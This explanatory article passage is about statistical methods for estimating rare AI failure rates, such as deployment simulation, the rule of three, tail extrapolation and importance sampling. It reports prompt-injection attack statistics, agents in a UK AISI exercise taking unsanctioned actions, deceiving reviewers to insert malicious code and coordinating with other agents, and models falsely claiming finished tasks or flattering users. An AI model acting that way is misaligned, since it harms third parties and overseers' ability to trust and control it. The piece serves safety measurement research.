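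Tools are harder to simulate because they depend on the outside world. A web search gives different results a month later, and an unreleased coding agent with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. For about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the researchers used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A detector based on GPT-5.4 then tried to identify the real run in pairs of real and simulated runs. It chose the simulated run 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the detector chose the simulated run only 11.6 percent of the time.

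Grading errors are harder to discover because the same graders produce both the forecast and the observed rate. If a grader misses half of all replies that encourage emotional reliance, both figures will be half the true rate, and the forecast will still look accurate. Agreement between them shows that the simulation resembles real use, but not that either rate is correct. Human reviewers would have to check the graders separately.

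### What the simulation leaves out

The researchers excluded OpenAI staff, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, the coding product Codex, and use through the API, the interface that other companies build on. For technical reasons, they left out conversations with file attachments.

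These exclusions could matter for sensitive subjects, which people may prefer to discuss in a temporary chat. Suppose the excluded conversations account for 20 percent of all turns and have five times the failure rate of the rest. The overall rate would then be 1.8 times the measured one. The check after release can't detect this difference, because it excludes the same kinds of conversations.

Graders also judge only the last reply in each simulated conversation. The user never answers the new model, so the simulation can't show whether a more flattering model would draw people into longer or more personal conversations. Williams and colleagues say that in early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This finding is reassuring about rates per turn, but not about harm that builds up over many replies that are each acceptable.

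### Can outsiders use public conversations instead?

Researchers without access to private conversations can run the same kind of simulation on WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let their anonymised conversations be published.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last reply to each of 100,000 WildChat conversations. The rates predicted from these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat test also correctly predicted, 63.9 percent of the time, which of two models would do better in a category, compared with about half the time for guessing.

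Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and that reasoning can show whether a false statement was a mistake or a lie. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the graders, the average error for categories of this kind rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They found that 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to about 100. Because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, the forecasts can still separate common failures from rare ones, but they can't show whether a new model fails twice as often as the last.

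The forecasts were much worse for six categories related to work by AI agents, such as claiming to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat is also a poor source of long conversations. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and in 3 percent the user only said hello.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, the two rankings nearly matched. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. They had no real traffic from the other companies, so the comparison doesn't show how well WildChat predicts failure rates for Claude or Gemini.

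### The detection floor

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Chatterji and colleagues counted 18 billion messages a week in 2025, and at that volume a behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages would occur about 90,000 times a week.

Even at the floor of one event per 200,000 messages, the estimate is very rough. A sample of 200,000 messages would contain one event on average, but about 37 percent of such samples would contain none. If a sample contains exactly one, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about a fortieth of the measured rate to almost six times that rate. To get within about 20 percent of the true rate, the researchers would need roughly 100 events, which would take about 20 million messages.

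An unfamiliar kind of failure has to be more common still for testers to notice it, because a single strange reply is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new type that appeared at least ten times in their 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They calculated a detection threshold of about 1 in 35,000, allowing for up to ten new types and a 5 percent chance of missing any of them. They found no new types, but one just below that threshold could occur half a million times a week at the 2025 volume.

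The search did have one success, in hindsight. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that a simulation would have revealed it before release. But this failure was common, so the result is weak evidence that the search would find rare ones.

### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose that testers run N independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

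(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/N

This is known as the rule of three. With the 100,000 samples in Sheahan and Carroll's test, a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003 percent has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. The next table shows how many failures are still possible in a week of 18 billion messages when a test finds none.

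| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 54 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 540,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 54,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 54 |

If testers see no failures in N trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N. This is a limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. The probability that the rate is below 3/N is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N. With one failure, the 95 percent bound rises to 4.7/N, and with ten failures it is about 17/N.

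The tests must be independent and resemble real use. A tester who asks one question 100,000 times learns little about other questions. If 1,000 conversations each supply 100 replies, the bound for traffic in general is between 3 in 1,000 and 3 in 100,000, depending on how similar the replies within a conversation are. In a September 2026 addition to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI likewise cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

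Testers can get a tighter bound by concentrating on the messages where failures are likely. In the hypothetical chatbot from earlier sections, 0.05 percent of messages are sensitive. A thousand clean tests on a random sample of those messages would put an upper bound of 0.3 percent on their failure rate, or 1.5 failures per million messages overall. A random sample of all traffic would need two million clean tests to give the same bound. This comparison assumes that the 0.05 percent figure is accurate and that the other messages produce no failures of the same kind.

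Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures: testers oversample risky conversations, then correct the result for the true share of such conversations. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the idea to benchmarks on which models rarely fail, by sampling mostly from the regions where failures are likely. The method measured error rates between 0.01 and 0.1 percent with a standard error of about 1 percent of the rate. At the lowest rate the paper compares, 0.0254 percent, random sampling would need about 39 million questions to match that precision. Another model failed 2.4 times as often on the same task, although both were right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

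### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

Testers can also estimate the risk of failures they haven't seen by measuring how likely each test query was to produce one. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, an Anthropic-led team, proposed doing this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a model's reply to a given query shows a given behaviour. Two queries may both get a safe reply on the first attempt even though one produces a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion.

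They define three measures of risk for a set of queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the set.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50 percent.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply if the model answers every query once.

Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose one of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 60 percent and the rest have zero. The worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are both 60 percent, and the behaviour frequency at the 50 percent threshold is 1 in 1,000. If every query instead has an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent, the worst-query risk is 0.1 percent and the behaviour frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63 percent. A developer could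 fix the first model by finding the one dangerous query, but the second model has no such query.

To forecast the worst query in a large deployment from a small test, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

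log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of such maxima approaches one of three families, and the straight line is characteristic of the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues argue for this family by analogy with how language models improve during training and then test whether it fits, but they don't prove that it must apply.

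They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score Q that only one query in n exceeds then follows from setting S(Q) = 1/n:

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The printed paper has log n − b in the last formula, which doesn't follow from the line before it and is probably a misprint. Converting Q back into a probability pₙ gives a power law:

−log pₙ = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

For example, suppose the fitted line implies that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the power law, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent. With the sign as printed, the formula would give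 99.6 percent for 100,000 queries.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For each of 19 topics, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may have differently shaped tails.

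The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, rather than a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

Forecasts of aggregate risk from a test of 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, so a forecast of 1 percent could easily correspond to an actual risk of 20 percent or 0.05 percent. Forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by a factor of about six on average.

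The method tended to overestimate the worst-query risk, which is safer than underestimating it. Its forecasts were too low only 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues compare the 34 percent with the 50 percent expected of an unbiased forecast, but the bias is probably stronger than that suggests, because even a forecast of exactly Q would be too low about 63 percent of the time. The chance that none of n queries exceeds Q is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37 percent. In a related experiment, the overestimates grew as the researchers extrapolated further.

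Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate from the model's internal probabilities. This underestimates the chance of a harmful reply in general, because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. The average error in the worst-query risk was only a factor of about 1.5.

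The longest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a week of ChatGPT messages would take more than seven. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but their experiments don't test this. The further the line is extended, the more a small error in its slope distorts the forecast.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

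The extrapolation needs an accurate elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by direct sampling takes tens of thousands of replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the number of replies needed with importance sampling, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events.

The researchers first create an unsafe version of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add the difference to its activity while it writes, which makes harmful replies far more common. They then sample replies from the unsafe version and correct for the fact that it produced them too often. The estimate from k replies is:

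(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 if a reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model would write exactly that reply, and q is the probability that the sampling model would.

Suppose the original model replies harmfully to a query once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so half the time. A sample of 500 replies from the original would most likely include no harmful ones, while 500 from the unsafe version would include about 250. Each of those 250 counts on average as 1/5,000 of a harmful reply, because the original replies harmfully 1/5,000 as often. They add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original's rate of 1 in 10,000.

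The technique fails if the unsafe version writes harmful replies that the original would never write, or rarely writes the harmful replies that the original would. The researchers therefore keep the two models' replies similar, either by mixing the models' probabilities for each word or by letting the unsafe version begin a reply and the original finish it. They used a tenth of the queries to choose the combination that gave the most stable estimates.

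The results for five open models and 313 harmful requests generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 replies per request, but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made things up in response to harmless but leading questions. The reduction in samples was largest where such replies were rarest.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated risk. The researchers had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 versions of each of 309 requests without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A sample of 10,000 is too small to confirm the first figure, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain the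 difference. A test that includes only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk, even if no determined attacker tries repeatedly.

The researchers then used 30 percent of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70 percent, and the predictions were accurate. This is easier than predicting the risk from new users. If they split the rewordings at random, as the description suggests, almost every request in the 70 percent also had rewordings in the 30 percent.

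Importance sampling of this kind requires access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude. The experiments also covered only small models and single replies. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid the need for access by varying the prompts. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme replies, and search for similar prompts that produce even more extreme replies. If 10 percent of prompts reach the first level of extremeness, 10 percent of those reach the second, and 10 percent of those reach the third, the probability of reaching the third level is 1 in 1,000.

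Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for excessively long replies, and tested ten of them for endless repetition as well. As few as 200 replies were enough for an estimate. But their random prompts are strings of word fragments that no user would send, and they say that their probabilities don't estimate how often either behaviour occurs in use.

### What each method assumes about future traffic

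Each result applies to future users only if the test messages resemble what those users will send. The methods differ in how much they depend on that resemblance.

| Method | Source of test messages | Assumption about future traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment Simulation | Recent conversations with the previous model | Users will bring the same mix of subjects and write to the new model as they did to the old one |
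| Simulation with WildChat | Volunteers' chats from 2023 and 2024 | Current use still resembles those chats |
| Rule of three | Any random sample | Future messages come from the same source as the tests, with the same risk |
| Extrapolation from the top ten scores | A sample of queries, written by a language model in the main experiments | Future queries come from the same source, and the tail stays on the fitted line |
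| Importance sampling | A fixed list of queries | None for a single query; for a total, the list must match the queries that users send |
| Random prompts | Artificial strings | None, because the result is not a rate in use |

Traffic changes even while the model stays the same. In most categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, the misbehaviour rate often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to allow for seasonal changes, but concluded that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

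The GPT-5 models were also similar products, so the study doesn't show how well a simulation would predict the effect of a major new feature. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot gets a voice mode that triples the share of sensitive messages from 0.05 to 0.15 percent. If it still answers 2 percent of them badly, undesired responses rise from 1 to 3 per 100,000 messages, though a test on old conversations would have predicted no change. A forecast is easier to correct if it gives the share of sensitive messages and the rate of bad answers separately, because the company can measure the new share within days of launch and multiply it by the 2 percent.

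## Which unit suits misuse and AI agents?

A rate over all interactions is a poor measure of misuse, because attackers are few, choose requests they expect to work, and try again after a refusal. Suppose 1,000 of the invented chatbot's 100 million users want help with a serious crime. Each makes 100 attempts a year, and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. The chatbot then helps with a crime 1,000 times in 500 billion messages, or once in 500 million. If the number of ordinary users doubled, that rate would halve, but the attackers would get as much help as before. Only 1 message in 5 million is an attempt, so tests on a random sample of ordinary traffic would probably miss these attempts.

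### One attempt, many attempts or a whole year

| Measure | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | assumed | 1% |
| Success within 100 attempts | 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ | 63% |
| Attackers who succeed in a year | 1,000 × 63% | about 630 |

The 63 percent comes from the same formula as a user's yearly risk, with attempts in place of interactions. Developers can use the success rate per attempt to check whether a new filter stops more of the same attacks than the old one. But that rate understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying and may need only one answer. The yearly figure matters most to the public, but it requires an estimate of how many people will try, which testing the model can't provide. Many of the 630 would still fail at the crime itself, so the number of harms would be smaller.

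Account bans reduce the number of attempts but don't change the success rate per attempt. If that rate were 1 percent and the company banned every attacker after five attempts, each attacker would have a 4.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can easily open a new account can keep trying.

Real attempts aren't independent. In an extreme case, the chatbot might always answer 10 of the 1,000 attackers and never answer the rest. The rate per attempt would still be 1 percent, but only 1 percent of attackers would succeed, however often they tried. Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, by learning from refusals or copying methods that worked for others.

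### Repeated attempts in system cards

Some published figures show how the chance of success grows with repeated attempts at prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The agent's user is usually the victim, not the attacker. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from a test that Gray Swan, a security firm, built with government institutes and AI developers. The test has 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they tended to work on more than one model.

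The table adds figures for two older models, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat, a technology news site. The last column shows what the single-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
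| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |

The tests differ, so the table doesn't show progress from the older models to the newer ones. In every row, though, attackers did worse than they would have if their attempts had been independent. Some scenarios are probably much harder to break than others, and most of the later attempts go to those. Compounding GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1 percent over 15 attempts would overestimate the risk almost twofold.

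Comparisons between models also depend on the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol is about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 to a single attempt, but ten times as vulnerable over 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

The Opus 5 card also reports a coding test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the same rate would have produced a breach in about 27 scenarios.

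The two measures can rank models differently. When filters checked incoming material for hidden instructions, 0.18 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.09 percent against Claude Sonnet 5. But the attacker breached Opus 5 in four scenarios and Sonnet 5 in five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic describes the test as deliberately permissive. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios against earlier models, whereas real attackers usually don't know their target's set-up and risk detection with every attempt.

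Results also vary between settings. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

Few developers publish such figures. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published, including the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that only Anthropic reported success over repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta gave no results for repeated attempts.

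The rate of success within k attempts still doesn't measure how many agents an attack reaches. A single malicious web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If a million agents running the same model read the page, the attack may succeed on nearly all of them or almost none.

### From red-team effort to expected harm per year

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help amateurs cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards and converts that time into expected harm per year:

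1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need.
2. A red team, a group that the developer pays to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain answers. The developer records how long each member takes and adds time for the account bans that a real attacker would face.
3. Experts estimate how many serious attempts people make each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success does.
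4. The developer calculates the expected harm with the assistant and subtracts the expected harm without it.

The formula for expected harm is:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of the time people spend on an attempt. An attempt is more than two weeks of work towards causing the harm, rather than a single message.

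In this model, safeguards affect only p(t). If getting past them takes 60 of an attacker's 100 days, the attacker gets as far as someone using an assistant without safeguards would in 40 days. Suppose that 20 people a year each spend 100 days on an attempt, and that each success causes $100 million in damage. Without the assistant, 1 percent would succeed. With an assistant that has no safeguards, 5 percent would succeed after 100 days and 2 percent after 40. The expected damage is then $20 million a year without the assistant, $100 million with the assistant but no safeguards, and $40 million with both, so releasing the assistant with safeguards adds $20 million a year.

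The printed formula for the risk without an assistant contains the success curve for an unprotected assistant. This is probably a misprint, because using that curve in the example would make the protected assistant appear to prevent $60 million of damage.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. The most influential assumption is probably that the number of attempts each year is fixed. Expected harm is proportional to this number, so any error in it causes the same percentage error in the harm estimate. The assistant could also raise the number by tempting people who would otherwise never have tried.

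The model also assumes that an attempt takes at least two weeks and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attacker needs. The second assumption fails if the assistant also makes a successful attack more destructive. Finally, the model assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected assistant, and that they gain nothing from making more requests per day.

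The sixth assumption is that attempts are independent. It fails if somebody publishes a method that defeats the safeguards for any request, because every attacker then saves time at once. Clymer and colleagues simulated this case with example values. Expected harm took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still needed time to finish. The imaginary developer had promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month. A month would be too slow for a harm that takes only a few days to carry out.

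Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so its output in dollars or deaths deserves little trust on its own. The model is more useful for showing which safeguards matter. In the example, a filter that added 20 days to the time attackers need would reduce p(t) by an amount the developer can estimate, whereas a rate per message would barely change.

### Actions, runs, hours and deployments

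An AI agent can act for hours after a single instruction, so the number of user messages is a poor measure of its opportunities to do harm. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an unusually detailed *Incident Report* on 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

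| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 | 0.16 |

The overall rate of 8 percent depends on how often AISI ran each model. The rate for Mythos 5 alone was 21 percent. The other five models had no failures in 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. Even if all five had the same failure rate, the result would be compatible with a rate of up to about 7 percent.

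AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible by permitted means. The public doesn't get the models in this form, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Like a score on hard prompts, the 8 percent applies only to the test conditions.

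AISI's report doesn't give the total number of actions or hours, so outsiders can't calculate a rate per action or per hour. The rate would be about 1 unsanctioned action in 6,400 if the average run had 1,000 actions, and about 1 in 64,000 if it had 10,000. An agent that divides its work into smaller steps therefore looks safer per action, even if it does the same damage.

Engineers who build a monitor that approves or blocks each step can still use a rate per action to estimate how many real problems to expect among the false alarms. Customers who give an agent many similar jobs need the rate per run. A rate per hour makes more sense for an agent that works continuously, such as one that watches a company's servers, because its run has no natural end. A total for the whole deployment covers everything a company's agents do over a period, so it includes harm that develops across several runs.

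Anyone reporting failures per hour also needs to specify whose hours they are counting. An agent may need only 20 minutes for work that would take a person four hours, so its failure rate would be 12 times as high per hour of its own time as per hour of human work. If a faster chip halved the 20 minutes, the rate per hour of the agent's time would double, though the agent would be no less reliable.

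### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Analysts can extend an hourly rate to longer tasks only if they know how that rate changes over time. The best data come from the research organisation METR and concern AI agents' success at tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour should complete half of the tasks that take an expert an hour.

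Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work, much as radioactive atoms decay. This would happen if a task consisted of many small steps and the agent had to get every one right. The chance of completing a task of length t would be:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Here T₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80 percent horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50 percent horizon.

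METR's measurements generally give a lower ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon than a constant failure rate would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's original estimates for that model as 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant failure rate would have put its 80 percent horizon at 93 minutes.

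The Opus 4.5 result is weak evidence on its own, because METR had few long tasks and its upper limit for the 50 percent horizon exceeded 20 hours. METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January with 228 tasks instead of 170, including more than twice as many tasks that take eight hours or longer. But the other models' ratios were also below 0.32.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the data:

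S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

In this formula, s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during a task if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons. Hamilton's curve and METR's own fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99 percent horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time) only a twentieth as long. Ord therefore considers 99 percent horizons deeply uncertain.

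*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't settle whether the failure rate falls within a task, because it compares different tasks. Suppose an agent's half-life is 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its failure rate is constant within every task, but its 80 percent horizon is about 40 minutes and its 50 percent horizon is about 3 hours, a ratio of 0.22. The rate appears to fall only because most of the longer tasks that the agent still completes are of the easier kind.

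Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, a model should be as likely to complete a one-hour task in both of two runs as to complete a two-hour task in one. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell in METR's data. In an older set of METR data, the five most capable models succeeded in both of two runs more often than a constant rate would predict, which suggests that their failure rate rises during a task.

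That second result is fragile. In newer data, it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people instead of estimating the time. The result could also mean that longer tasks are harder for an agent than expected from how long they take people. Until researchers test the same task at several lengths, a rate measured in two-hour runs is a poor basis for predicting failures in twenty-hour runs.

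None of these failures is necessarily harmful, since an agent may simply give up after an hour. Harm can also occur in runs that count as successes, such as when an agent completes its job by deceiving somebody. AISI concluded that its agents took unsanctioned actions to complete the exercise, so the persistence that helps an agent finish long tasks may also make it more dangerous. To estimate harmful actions per hour, researchers would have to record when each one occurred during a run.

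### Success in every run

An attacker who tries many times needs only one success, but a company that gives an agent the same job every day needs every run to go well. An agent that stays within its instructions in 99 percent of runs has a 37 percent chance of doing so in all of 100 independent runs.

Repeated runs are often more alike than this calculation assumes. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning the agent succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs were independent, about 60 percent would be expected to be unanimous. In another analysis Zhao cites, the 50 percent horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when the agent had to succeed in all four of four runs than when it had to succeed in a single run. With a constant failure rate, it would be four times shorter.

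A company can use this by testing an agent several times on the job it wants done. If the agent succeeds every time, it is likely to be more reliable on that job than its average score suggests. Harmful actions might also be concentrated in a few kinds of task, but METR's data don't show this because they cover only success and failure.

### Harm across runs and users

User-years work badly for agents because one person can start a thousand runs in an afternoon, and the people at risk may never have used the system. In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to get it accepted. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. If the attempt had succeeded, the victims would have been the people using the project's software, who need not have used the agent.

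Harm can also develop over several runs. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts and other material. Later agents found and used these. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent and weren't separate incidents. The runs therefore weren't independent, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the 8 percent, about 4 to 15 percent, is too narrow because it assumes independent runs.

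The deployment is the most suitable unit for connected actions like these. An investigator could report one main chain of events in a deployment of 122 runs and list the 19 actions within it. Even this count can be incomplete if agents from two companies build on each other's work, because each company's records would contain only part of the chain.

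## Is harm rising because AI is less safe or because it is used more?

The number of recorded AI incidents can rise even while AI systems become safer. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how much people use the systems, how often that use leads to harm, and how often somebody notices and reports the harm:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

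Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and harms 1 in 10,000 of them in a year, and journalists report 1 in 100 of those cases. Of the 1,000 people harmed, 10 appear in the news. The next year, the number of users doubles, the developer halves the risk per user, and journalists take more interest and report 1 in 25 cases. The chatbot still harms 1,000 people, but 40 of them appear in the news. Someone who reads only the news would think the chatbot had become four times as dangerous, even though each user's risk had halved.

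### What incident databases record

Most public counts of AI incidents come from two databases of news reports. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news articles. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

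A harm enters a database only if it passes six filters. Somebody has to detect it, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. If half the cases that reached each filter passed it, 1 harm in 64 would enter the database. The real share varies widely between harms. A shocking reply from an American chatbot is likely to get in, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't.

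Duplicates also distort the count. The OECD monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a later article about the same death can become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases of US chatbots and self-harm and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Without duplicates and general stories, the count was one harm for 2024 and four for 2025. Even if these were a random sample of all such harms, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change would range from a fall of more than half to an almost 200-fold rise.

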